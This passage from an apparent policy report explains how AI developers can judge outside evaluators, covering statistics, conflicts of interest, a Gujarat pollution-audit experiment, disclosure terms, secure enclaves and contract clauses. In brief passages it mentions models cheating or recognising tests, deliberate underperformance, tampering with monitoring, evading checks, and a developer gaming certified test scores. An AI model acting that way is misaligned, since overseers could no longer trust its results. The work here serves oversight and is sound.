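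Losing the outsider's fresh view is a more serious worry. If the in-house team and the evaluator start to think alike, they will overlook the same things. The in-house team may also dismiss a strange attack because the company doesn't test that way. Cohen and Levinthal think that a group that shares too much specialised knowledge can become closed to outside ideas, which is known as the "not-invented-here" syndrome. They cite a finding that project groups communicate less with outsiders the longer their members have worked together.

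They recommend that people share enough knowledge to understand each other but also know many different things. As an example, they describe Japanese firms that moved research staff into marketing and manufacturing, often for several years. A developer could similarly rotate people through its checking team. It could also let the evaluator work alone at first and compare notes afterwards, which preserves the evaluator's fresh view while still giving it information that might help it find more.

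A good relationship with an evaluator creates a less obvious risk, because a developer that has trusted the same evaluator for years may let its own team shrink until nobody can tell whether the trust is still deserved. Sako, Chondrakis and Vaaler (2016) argue that firms that build commitment and trust with suppliers have lower contracting costs, and so buy more and make less themselves.

### The smallest useful team

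The smallest useful team has four functions, though one person may be able to handle two of them.

A measurement specialist checks whether a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. If an evaluator reports that a model solved 12 of 40 tasks, or 30%, the true rate could plausibly be from about 16% to 44% because there are so few tasks. A developer whose limit is 40% therefore cannot be confident that the model is below it. NIST has published statistical models that can often measure this kind of uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, and illustrated them with results from 22 frontier models.

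The specialist should also ask whether the evaluator tuned its prompts on the same tasks it used for the final score. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests setting aside two to five tasks for exploration, using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and keeping 20–30% for the final score. On a 40-task test, that would leave only 8 to 12 tasks for the final score.

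A domain expert judges whether an evaluator's tasks resemble the real danger. In biology, the expert might notice that a test covers textbook facts when novices usually fail at troubleshooting experiments. A developer that relies heavily on outside evaluators in several areas will need more than one expert, since a virologist cannot assess a cybersecurity test.

For the third function, the developer needs an engineer who can inspect test environments and logs to find out which model version the evaluator called, whether a tool crashed halfway through a run, and what the test machines could reach on the network.

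Someone outside the product team has to decide how much weight an evaluator's result deserves, because the product team has the most to lose from a delay. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) describes how OpenAI made a broader decision, whether safeguards were sufficient for deployment: an advisory group made a recommendation, company leaders could accept or reject it, and a board committee oversaw the decision. The person judging the evaluator's result should put their decision in writing before the release meeting, where people can easily set aside doubts about a test to meet a launch date.

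A developer needs more than one well-informed person. Cohen and Levinthal warn against relying on a few "gatekeepers" to translate outside knowledge, because their colleagues also need some background to understand it. If executives cannot follow an argument about 12 tasks out of 40, the verdict may not change anything.

### Tools for the checking team

The team needs its own set of test items that the developer never publishes. It can run them on each new model to work out what score to expect from the evaluator, then compare that with the score the evaluator reports. Because the developer also trains the model, the team has to keep the items out of the training data. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) mentions respecting canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that let a training team find and remove test material.

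The team can check the evaluator's setup using older models with well-known scores. If the evaluator's harness gives an old model a far lower score than other groups have published, the elicitation may be weak or the model may be running with the wrong settings. A matching score is less informative, because the old model may have seen the questions in training, and a harness that suits it may be too simple to show what a newer model can do.

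When transcripts are long, developers need an automated scanner, which is another model that looks for cheating, refusals or signs that the tested model recognised a test. The International Network recommends checking these scanners against human labels. If people find cheating in 20 transcripts and the scanner flags only 12 of them, it has missed 40% of the cases, and its report of "no cheating found" is weak evidence that none occurred. The team still has to decide which transcripts people should read.

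The team can take some of its questions from published checklists. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results. The international network's guidance followed in July. The network wrote its guidance for evaluators, but a buyer can turn the instructions into questions, such as which settings the evaluator tried and discarded, how many times it ran each task, and whether it kept the logs of both the scoring model and the model being tested.

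These documents cover only part of what developers buy. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists what the network's guidance excludes, including red-teaming, tests of agents and studies of how much a model helps people. The guidance would help Larkfield with a biology question set but hardly at all with safeguards. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method for organisations that design their own tests in areas without a suitable benchmark.

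### Options for small developers and closed fields

A small developer may not need an outside evaluation. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the EU code requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators unless they have shown that the model is about as safe as an accepted one, or they cannot find any evaluators after reasonable efforts. But a company that is exempt because it found no evaluator has learned nothing about its model in the process.

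The comparison with a safer model is also difficult. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences, and must not raise materially different risks. The company must also know the reference model well. It can assume this for another company's model only if it has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters. A start-up therefore cannot simply claim that its model is less capable than a large company's closed model.

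Several small developers could share a reviewer, such as a virologist who checks biology evaluations for all of them. The reviewer would see the work of several evaluators, which even a large developer's own expert may not. But the reviewer would need time inside each company to learn its models, much as a nuclear licensee puts contractors through its own induction. The companies would also have to trust someone who sees their rivals' unreleased work. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues propose brokering relationships between AI companies and outside evaluators, which might also help small companies find a reviewer to share.

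Government institutes are a natural choice for tests that are dangerous or secret. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes and found that public bodies do more of the work where possible harm is high, risks are uncertain, information is sensitive and claims are costly to check. Public bodies are heavily involved at every step in aviation, while private auditors collect and judge the evidence on radio devices. The researchers did not measure which arrangements work better.

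But a small developer cannot count on getting an institute's time. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the AI Security Institute's safety evaluation team as one of the world's largest, but the institute's mission is to inform governments. NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will initially focus on large vision-language models, so it would not give Larkfield a second biology score.

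Even in classified fields, a developer can run some of the relevant tests itself. Thurnherr and colleagues note that private companies struggle to work with classified material at scale, but they warn against overestimating how much of it evaluations need. Much of the work on biological risk requires no clearance. For example, a developer can test how well a model helps someone troubleshoot a laboratory method. If the model does very well but an institute reports no danger from its secret test, the developer has good reason to ask for an explanation, even if it can never see the questions.

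If nobody in-house can judge an evaluator's work, hiring a second evaluator may be the best use of the money. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and each red team would find half of such flaws. One clean report lowers the chance to about 33%, and a second lowers it to 20% if the two teams' misses are independent. If both teams use the same library of attacks, the second report adds almost nothing, so the developer should ask about their methods before paying for both.

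## Choosing an evaluator: credentials, conflicts of interest and who pays

A developer choosing between two red teams can only partly check what they say about their methods. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* quotes Shea Brown, head of the AI assurance firm BABL AI, who feels sorry for clients because they cannot tell from outside whether a company can do this work. Its staff may have impressive LinkedIn profiles but no experience of the work. Large companies tend to call one of a few recognised names. Brown would probably benefit from the accreditation he recommends, but his complaint is plausible.

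### What a developer can check before signing

Past work that somebody else could test is the best thing to ask about. An evaluator might have published its method, released old test items, or reported a jailbreak that the client then reproduced. Larkfield, the invented start-up, could ask a red team for three past findings and the name of someone at each client who tried to reproduce them. If the clients reproduced all three, the red team has found real flaws before. But the red team chose which three to show, and Larkfield can't learn from them what flaws the red team missed.

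The developer should also ask who will do the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time to assess frontier AI. It puts METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. In an organisation that small, a good record may be the work of two or three people who have since left. Larkfield's part-time virologist could learn a lot about what the biology evaluator's lead scientist knows by talking to them for an hour, but not how many hours the scientist will spend on Larkfield's model. A lead evaluator can also put its name on work that a subcontractor actually does. The paper cites evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors must sign their findings, so it seems worth asking the lead evaluator to sign.

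A developer can easily ask an evaluator for a security certificate such as ISO 27001, which shows that an outside body has examined how the evaluator manages information security. That matters if the evaluator will hold an unreleased model's outputs. But the certificate is easy to overrate, because a certified evaluator can still connect a test machine to the internet by mistake.

Financial ties include fees, shares, consulting work and job offers. Financial auditors often consider their independence threatened once a single client supplies 10% or 15% of their firm's annual fees. If all its clients paid the same, an evaluator would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers. Shares are also a problem because many of the best experts used to work for AI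 companies and cannot easily sell stock in a private firm. They would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose any they hold.

An evaluator that takes no fees may still depend on a developer for access to its models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests without controlling the computing power, funding and model access had at most partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because the paper's definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests. But the paper makes a useful distinction between grants, which it treats as the evaluator's own resources, and credits from a provider, which it treats as only partly the evaluator's own. On that view,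 METR's donations make it more independent than its free model access does.

An evaluator with other clients depends less on any one developer, and those clients can give references. But the evaluator may carry secrets between rivals, and its mistakes can affect all of its clients at once, as with the four developers that relied on Irregular.

### What formal credentials test

A developer can ask whether an evaluator meets AEF-1, a voluntary standard for independent AI evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, RAND, SecureBio and five other organisations founded in December 2025. According to Adan and colleagues, AEF-1 covers whether the evaluator had enough access, computing power and time, and whether it controlled its methods and the presentation of its results. Brundage and colleagues add that it requires disclosure of conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.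 The standard covers the conditions and conduct of an evaluation but does not test skill, so a red team could meet it and still miss most of the jailbreaks.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to addressing evaluators' skill. It requires external evaluators to have expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and adequate information security, but these conditions are general and no examination checks them. The code is in operation, but signing it is voluntary. Companies that sign and comply are presumed to meet the corresponding duties in the EU's AI Act, according to Brundage and colleagues, who in January 2026 listed Meta and Chinese AI companies among those that had not signed.

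ISO/IEC 17025, one of two international standards already in use, sets requirements for testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditation body checks whether a laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests, and the laboratory must compare its results with those of other laboratories where possible. Of the existing credentials, this is the closest to a skills test. Accreditation applies to specified methods, so it suits a fixed set of biology questions with a fixed scoring method much better than a red team that invents new attacks.

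ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems. The requirements cover competence to audit a company's policies, responsibilities and records. Larkfield could reasonably hire an organisation that meets the standard to check whether its staff follow their own release procedure, but the credential would not show that the organisation has hacking skills.

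Being on a state registry would probably be even weaker evidence of skill. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct. Enrolment would make an auditor easier to trace and complain about. SB 813, another 2025 California proposal, would have state-designated private bodies certify AI developers. Illinois's SB 315 also concerns outside audits of developers. A buyer should check the current text and legal status of all three before giving an evaluator credit for complying with them.

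AI evaluation has unusually little accreditation. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit schemes in fields from children's products to greenhouse gases. In six third-party schemes, the audited company chose and paid the auditor. All six required accreditation, but only two required companies to change auditors, or the people leading the audit, after a set time.

### AI Assurance Levels

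A credential describes an organisation, but a developer also needs to know how much a particular engagement can establish. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. They use the word "auditor" because they want outsiders to examine a whole company, including its security and decisions, as well as its models.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Who does it | What it can still miss |
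|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One organisation or small team that discloses its conflicts | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Accredited evaluators with several sources of income, disclosed terms and cooling-off periods | Problems in systems nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud |
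| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Accredited lead auditors and subcontractors, probably with government involvement | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

The authors call their cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, and in January 2026 they thought the two highest levels were not yet feasible. Some of them work for organisations that would do these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in demand for audits. The table still helps readers avoid concluding too much from a cheap engagement. If Larkfield pays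 for three weeks of API access, it should not tell its board that the model lacks an ability that would take months to bring out.

The levels mainly describe how hard it would be for a company to mislead its auditor. Larkfield worries instead that the auditor's work is poor and Larkfield can't tell. A strong team and a weak one could both do an AAL-1 audit with the same access, and the label would not distinguish them.

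### When the customer is also the subject

An evaluator's customer is usually the developer whose product it is judging, and that developer decides whether to hire it again and whether to give it the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can implicitly pressure evaluators to soften their conclusions, even if nobody asks them to. A fee that doesn't depend on the result removes only the most direct form of this pressure.

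The developer can also influence the result by helping to choose the questions. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that "a hundred percent of the time" she works with the client to define what counts as good, because clear standards don't exist. This can make a test fit the product better. But Raji and colleagues describe how Pymetrics, which makes hiring software, compromised its audit by helping to frame the auditors' questions. Another hiring company, HireVue, controlled the scope of its audit and routed communication about the results through its public relations staff.

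A developer has more reason to check an evaluator's bad results than its good ones, and this can mislead it about the evaluator's accuracy. Suppose a red team examines 100 safeguards, of which 20 have a serious flaw. It finds 14 of these flaws and wrongly reports flaws in 8 other safeguards. If the developer re-examines only the 22 bad results, it will find the 8 mistakes and conclude that 36% of the flaws the red team reports are not real. It will not find the 6 flaws the red team missed. The red team learns that the developer disputes bad results and pays for good ones without dispute, and next year it can appear more accurate by reporting fewer problems.

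The developer should still check, because an evaluator that nobody can criticise has little reason to be careful. It should decide what to check before it sees the results, and pick results to check at random from both the good and the bad. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors and add evidence at set points, and would keep its objections and the auditor's answers on record. Readers of the final report could then see whether a conclusion became milder because of new evidence or because the company complained.

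The developer should also avoid buying other services from the same evaluator. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found financial auditors did lower-quality work for clients who were willing to buy other services from them later. They cite another study in which car emissions testers with more chances to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that broke the limits. An evaluator that hopes to sell Larkfield a monitoring product may also be reluctant to annoy it.

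### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when these incentives change comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to pay for a yearly environmental audit. At each plant in the experiment, a private firm measured pollution in three seasons and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

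Gujarat's auditors already had credentials. Members of each four-person team needed relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify the team every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the measurements alone should have cost at most plants. Auditors often seem to have skipped some measurements and made up the numbers.

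Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years to test a different arrangement. They included all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions and randomly assigned half the plants in each region to a treatment group. The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors.

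In the treatment group, each plant had to use a randomly assigned auditor. Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. An independent technical agency back-checked a random sample of each auditor's readings by measuring the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew there was a 20% chance of a back-check, but the visits were unannounced. At the start of the second year, auditors learned that their pay would depend on their accuracy, as measured by the back-checks.

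Near the end of the second year, the agency also back-checked some plants in the control group, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what the agency measured in both groups. These percentages are approximate, because they come from adding up the study's regression estimates:

| Readings within the legal limit | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the treatment group |
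|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old one, auditors hired by the plants reported a suspiciously high 37% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, while back-checks found only 10% in that range. The auditors probably thought a reading just under the limit was less likely to attract the regulator's attention than one far below it.

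Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they too were less likely to report compliance at plants in the treatment group than at those in the control group. This suggests the arrangement changed how auditors behaved, rather than just bringing in more honest ones.

Average pollution in the treatment group then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary), and the dirtiest plants cut the most. That makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and those plants could no longer count on an auditor to hide their pollution.

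It is hard to know which part of the arrangement produced the results, because every plant in the treatment group got all of it. Plants could no longer dismiss auditors they disliked, auditors who invented readings might get caught, and the higher fee gave auditors more to lose if they were. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they thought some would fail alone. For example, a central pool that let plants choose their auditors would still let them shop for a lenient one. They also found signs that the accuracy bonus in the second year helped in its own right, but this evidence is weaker because they had not randomised when the bonus began.

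Gujarat's regulator adopted much of the arrangement. In 2012 the regulator's leaders approved random allocation, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research. The changes took effect in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also credits the experiment with leading to the reform.

The effect probably exists in AI too, but not at the same size. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results, let alone in 29% of cases. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a red team's search for jailbreaks. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them at random, but random assignment changes little if only two organisations can run a difficult biology test.

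Another difference is that the plants presumably had a good idea of how much they polluted and bought the reports to satisfy a regulator. A developer may not know whether its model is dangerous, and then it wants the truth. Once it needs the report to satisfy a regulator or reassure customers, its situation is much more like that of the Gujarat plants. Letting a developer choose its own evaluator is therefore easier to justify when the developer wants to find problems than when it wants to persuade others that there are none.

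### Who should choose and pay

Most developers, including members of the Frontier Model Forum, currently choose their own evaluators and negotiate the terms privately. This has advantages, because the developer knows which abilities of a new model are surprising, can pick a suitable specialist, and can arrange secure access before release. It can also quickly replace an evaluator who does bad work, but that same freedom lets it drop one who does good work and finds something embarrassing. Raji and colleagues cite research on car inspections, where owners who can choose their inspector go to the lenient ones, which pushes inspectors to become more lenient. Outsiders might not notice this happening in AI evaluations, since developers sometimes don't disclose who the evaluator was.

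A developer that chooses its own evaluator can still limit its discretion. Larkfield could commit to the same evaluator for its next three releases, so it can't drop the evaluator after one bad report. It could also draw lots between two equally qualified candidates, or have a board committee choose. These steps take little effort, but Larkfield's executives could abandon any they haven't written into a contract.

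Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that developers can't choose whichever evaluator accepts the least access or the most control over publication. They would add public registers of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods for people who move between evaluators and developers, and limits on consulting. Companies could start on most of this without a new law. One objection is that Gujarat also had sensible rules on certification and on changing auditors, and they failed while the plants chose and paid their auditors. Brundage and colleagues accept that payment is a problem, and they call for urgent research on alternatives, with progress by the end of 2026.

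An oversight board could have more force. Raji and colleagues suggest one that sets standards for AI auditors, disciplines those who break them and decides whether to require rotation. They also see benefits in letting a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Some evidence suggests that such boards help. In one study, financial auditors that the board could inspect did better work than auditors, typically of foreign companies, that it could not inspect. But the American board left companies paying their own auditors, so it supervises the conflict of interest without removing it.

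A board with real powers needs legislation, and its standards may take years to change while AI models change in months. Public testers can also overlook important questions, even when they have no client to please. Raji and colleagues point out that before 2019 NIST's regular face recognition tests did not measure differences between demographic groups, and outside researchers had to show that the problem mattered. An official evaluator should therefore probably not be the only one allowed to test a model.

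A pooled fund would stop individual developers from choosing their evaluators and paying them directly. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated that a top company would contribute $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide which evaluators qualify, and select and pay them. Evaluators who worked with only one company would have to rotate.

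This proposal is the closest to the Gujarat arrangement, so it has the best evidence behind it, but it is still incomplete. The Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial money, so the companies could together withhold funding if they disliked the fund's evaluators. They would also still control access to their models. The proposal calls for sufficient access and for penalties against companies that retaliate, but somebody would have to enforce them. It also has no back-checks like Gujarat's, which may have been essential. A fund can pick a bad evaluator too, and if it sends the same one to every company, that evaluator will miss the same kinds of problems at all of them.

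Insurers could pay instead. They lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate tests. Brundage and colleagues think paying through insurers deserves particular attention, but they do not recommend any one method of payment because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Koivula and Tlaie are more cautious about insurance because the harm from AI could be global, which makes it much harder to insure than a car accident.

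The latest proposal is to embed third-party evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, and Anthropic committed to it on its own. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same.

An embedded evaluator could watch a risky decision as the company makes it, instead of receiving one model for three weeks. This resembles the continuing access at AAL-3. But AAL-3 also requires several accredited auditors and funding from outside the company, and embedding an evaluator provides neither. The developer could still choose, pay and dismiss the evaluator.

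Evaluators may also become more lenient after working with the same company for years. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which inspectors were easier on sites they had inspected before. Another study found that credit-rating teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with clients. Frequent rotation means that newcomers must spend time learning how the company's systems work, and the evidence that it improves financial audits is mixed. It would be reasonable to stagger the changes so that an evaluator who knows the company always works with one who doesn't, and better still if the company chose neither of them.

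## What to require in the contract when methods stay secret

An evaluator will probably keep its test items and harness secret, no matter who chooses and pays it. The developer can still ask for evidence about them, such as how many attempts the model got at each task, without seeing the tasks themselves. These requests belong in the contract, because an evaluator has little reason to look up old settings once it has delivered its report and been paid.

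### From a signed description to full inspection

The options below run from least to most revealing. Each supports some of the four claims behind a result: competence, validity, work done as described, and containment.

| What the evaluator provides | Claims it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A signed description of its methods, staff and security | Work as described, weakly: a false statement becomes a breach of contract | Anything the evaluator is mistaken about |
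| Summary statistics | Validity and work as described, in part | Bad scoring behind tidy numbers |
| Sample items it has since retired | Validity | The current items may be worse |
| A run record | Work as described; containment, in part | The evaluator writes the record itself |
| Review by a trusted third person | Validity and work as described; competence, in part | The reviewer may miss things or favour one side |
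| Full inspection | All four, as far as reading can | Whatever neither side thought to test |

A good description is specific enough to ask questions about. METR (2026), for example, describes how it protects developers' secrets. Only researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's outputs, staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and each evaluation gets its own private copy of the agent code. Six months later, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Careful written controls can't rule out incidents, so the contract must also specify what happens after one.

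Summary statistics can show that a score is misleading. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks and refuses 30. Its score is 50%, but it solved 71% of the tasks it attempted. If the evaluator meant to measure ability, the 50% score may be too low.

Retired items let the developer's own expert judge whether the tasks resemble the real danger. An evaluator that chooses which items to reveal will naturally pick its best ones, but simple cryptography can prevent this. Before the test, the evaluator adds random text to each item and gives the developer a digital fingerprint of the result, a short code that changes if anyone alters the item. The random text keeps anyone from guessing the contents from the code. After the test, the developer picks ten fingerprints at random, and the evaluator reveals and retires those items. This gives the developer a fair sample while keeping the other items secret.

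A third party could read everything and tell the developer only its conclusions. Bucknall and colleagues suggest an intermediary who sees the whole evaluation, but warn that the intermediary must be unbiased and that developers may not want to give up control. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists safeguards that other industries use when outsiders see a company's secrets, such as on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts and logs of every file opened. The paper proposes them to protect the developer's secrets, but they could also protect an evaluator's harness from the reviewer.

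A developer that fully inspected a red team's methods would have to keep everything it read out of its training data, and it still couldn't tell how many attacks the red team had missed.

### What OpenAI and the Canadian institute ask evaluators to disclose

The playbook that OpenAI published in May 2026 recommends that evaluators disclose six things:

- the claim, meaning whether the test compares systems, estimates the most a model can do, or tests safeguards;
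- enough about the tasks for readers to understand what skills or failures they test;
- the system tested, including the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards;
- the budget, including tokens, attempts, time and cost;
- the elicitation methods, and how closely the test matches the broader claim;
- the checks for problems such as cheating, refusals, leaked answers and deliberate underperformance, and how confirmed cases changed the score.

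OpenAI also wants the expected cost of each success where it applies. That figure can make a low score look more serious. If a model succeeds once in 50 attempts and each attempt costs $20, an attacker pays about $1,000 per success, which many attackers could afford.

OpenAI asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. Any developer could ask for a baseline on a harness it knows. This is especially useful when the developer can't see the evaluator's harness, because if the model performs worse in the secret harness than in the familiar one, the evaluator's elicitation is probably weak.

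The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be open by default. At a minimum, it says, they should state the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It accepts three main reasons for withholding material: the data is dangerous, the findings would help attackers, or the test items could leak into training data. An evaluator that withholds dangerous items should explain how it created and validated them, and perhaps provide invented examples. Developers may get more detail than the public, including the vulnerabilities they need to fix.

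The two documents overlap a lot, but their differences matter for a contract. OpenAI asks for much more detail about budgets and harnesses. The Canadian institute asks for disclosure of conflicts of interest and for confidence intervals (the plausible range around a score), neither of which is among OpenAI's six items.

OpenAI and the Canadian institute also differ on secrecy. OpenAI's list is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", which could cover almost anything an evaluator would rather not share. The Canadian institute's reasons for withholding material don't include protecting a product. A developer could take OpenAI's six items, add the two that are missing, and let the evaluator withhold material only for the institute's reasons. Commercial secrets would need their own clause that lists them by name, so that an evaluator could protect its attack library but not the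 number of attempts it made.

OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn standards into practical criteria for assessing AI systems. Until it does, each developer will probably have to negotiate these details itself.

### Secrets on both sides

Bucknall and colleagues say there is a mutual privacy problem when each side needs something that the other wants to hide. For example, an evaluator may want to examine the model's internal workings, while the developer wants to watch the evaluator's activity to make sure it stays within agreed limits. Watching that activity could reveal the test items.

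Evaluators often want the developer to promise not to log their prompts. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators may have no way to verify such a promise. The developer can also break it by accident, for instance if a forgotten backup ends up in a training set. Evaluators can't easily insist on better terms, because testing is mostly voluntary and the developer can back out. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as a "lopsided power dynamic".

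A developer that promises not to record an evaluator's prompts and the model's replies gives up its own copy of what happened. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to log the time, model version and number of tokens for each request, but none of the text. It can then check whether the evaluator put in roughly the effort it claimed. The evaluator keeps the transcripts for an agreed period, say two years, and gives the developer a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's file. If there is a dispute, the developer can use the fingerprints to check whether the transcripts have been changed.

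### What hardware and cryptography can prove

Researchers have tried to replace some of these promises with secure enclaves, which are sealed areas inside a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory and signs a fingerprint of the software running there. Both sides check this fingerprint before they send any secrets, so each knows which program will handle them.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that takes an encrypted model, test code and test data, runs the test in an enclave, and signs a statement linking all three to the result. The prototype worked, but only with a small Llama model compressed to fit. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version.

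GPUs with built-in enclaves should greatly reduce the computing this requires. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used one to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts that no model had ever processed. They claim, citing an Nvidia article, that the enclave adds less than 5% to the computing work. Staff at AVERI, the nonprofit evaluator, encrypted the prompts and judged the answers. Google's model weights and AVERI's prompts both stayed secret. The researchers believe this was the first such test to protect both a frontier-class commercial model and another organisation's closed benchmark.

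They also describe a way for each side to hide parts of its code. The enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. But Google would have had to rewrite too much of its model software to follow this rule, so AVERI accepted some code it couldn't inspect. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google, though less than if it had sent its prompts through an ordinary API.

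The hardware also has weaknesses. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Institute of Technology extracted secret keys from enclaves, including those that use the Intel technology in the Google pilot, by placing a device between a computer's processor and its memory. The attack requires physical access, so an evaluator still has to trust whoever houses the machine, which was in Google's cloud during the pilot.

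Larger models will need enclaves that span many machines, which the pilot did not attempt. Even for a small model, Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

A zero-knowledge proof would require less trust in hardware. It shows mathematically that someone did a calculation correctly, without revealing the private inputs. In principle, it could prove that a score came from a particular model while keeping the model secret. But *Beyond Training* (2026) says that such proofs take far too much computing power to be commercially viable for frontier models, and that none of the four vendors it examined offers them.

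A valid proof can also support a misleading score. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest developer that knew the test data could design its training data around it. In one attack, a model could earn a certificate for over 99% accuracy on the test set but score less than 30% on new samples of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes examined were at least partly vulnerable. The paper's remedy is to make the test data independent of the model and its training data. A contract can do much of this with little effort by requiring the developer to give the evaluator a fingerprint of the finished model before the evaluator chooses test items that the developer has never seen.

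*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would reveal nothing to either side except the final result. That would protect the evaluator's items well, but the developer couldn't judge the score. An enclave can prove which model, code and data produced a score, but not that the tasks were good or that the evaluator knew how to elicit the model's abilities. It would be more useful after a trusted reviewer had approved the evaluator's code, because it could then prove that the approved code ran.

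### Three clauses for defects found later

After the 2026 incidents involving Irregular's test environment, a commentary in SC Media proposed three contract clauses that need no new technology.

Under the first clause, the evaluator keeps a dated run record for every run. For a cyber test of Larkfield's model by an invented evaluator called Norwick, one record might look like this:

| Field | Run 37 (invented example) |
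|---|---|
| Date | 12 March |
| Harness version | 4.2 |
| Network access in effect | Practice network only, according to the firewall |
| Targets | Practice network C, 14 machines |
| Model and safeguards | Release candidate 3, refusals switched off |
| Shared with other clients | Yes: the server that supplies software packages |
| Evidence kept | Transcript and network log 0037, until March two years later |

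The entry for network access should describe what the machine could actually reach. If Norwick just copies in the intended setting, the record will be wrong whenever the machine's access differed from that setting, which is when Larkfield needs the record.

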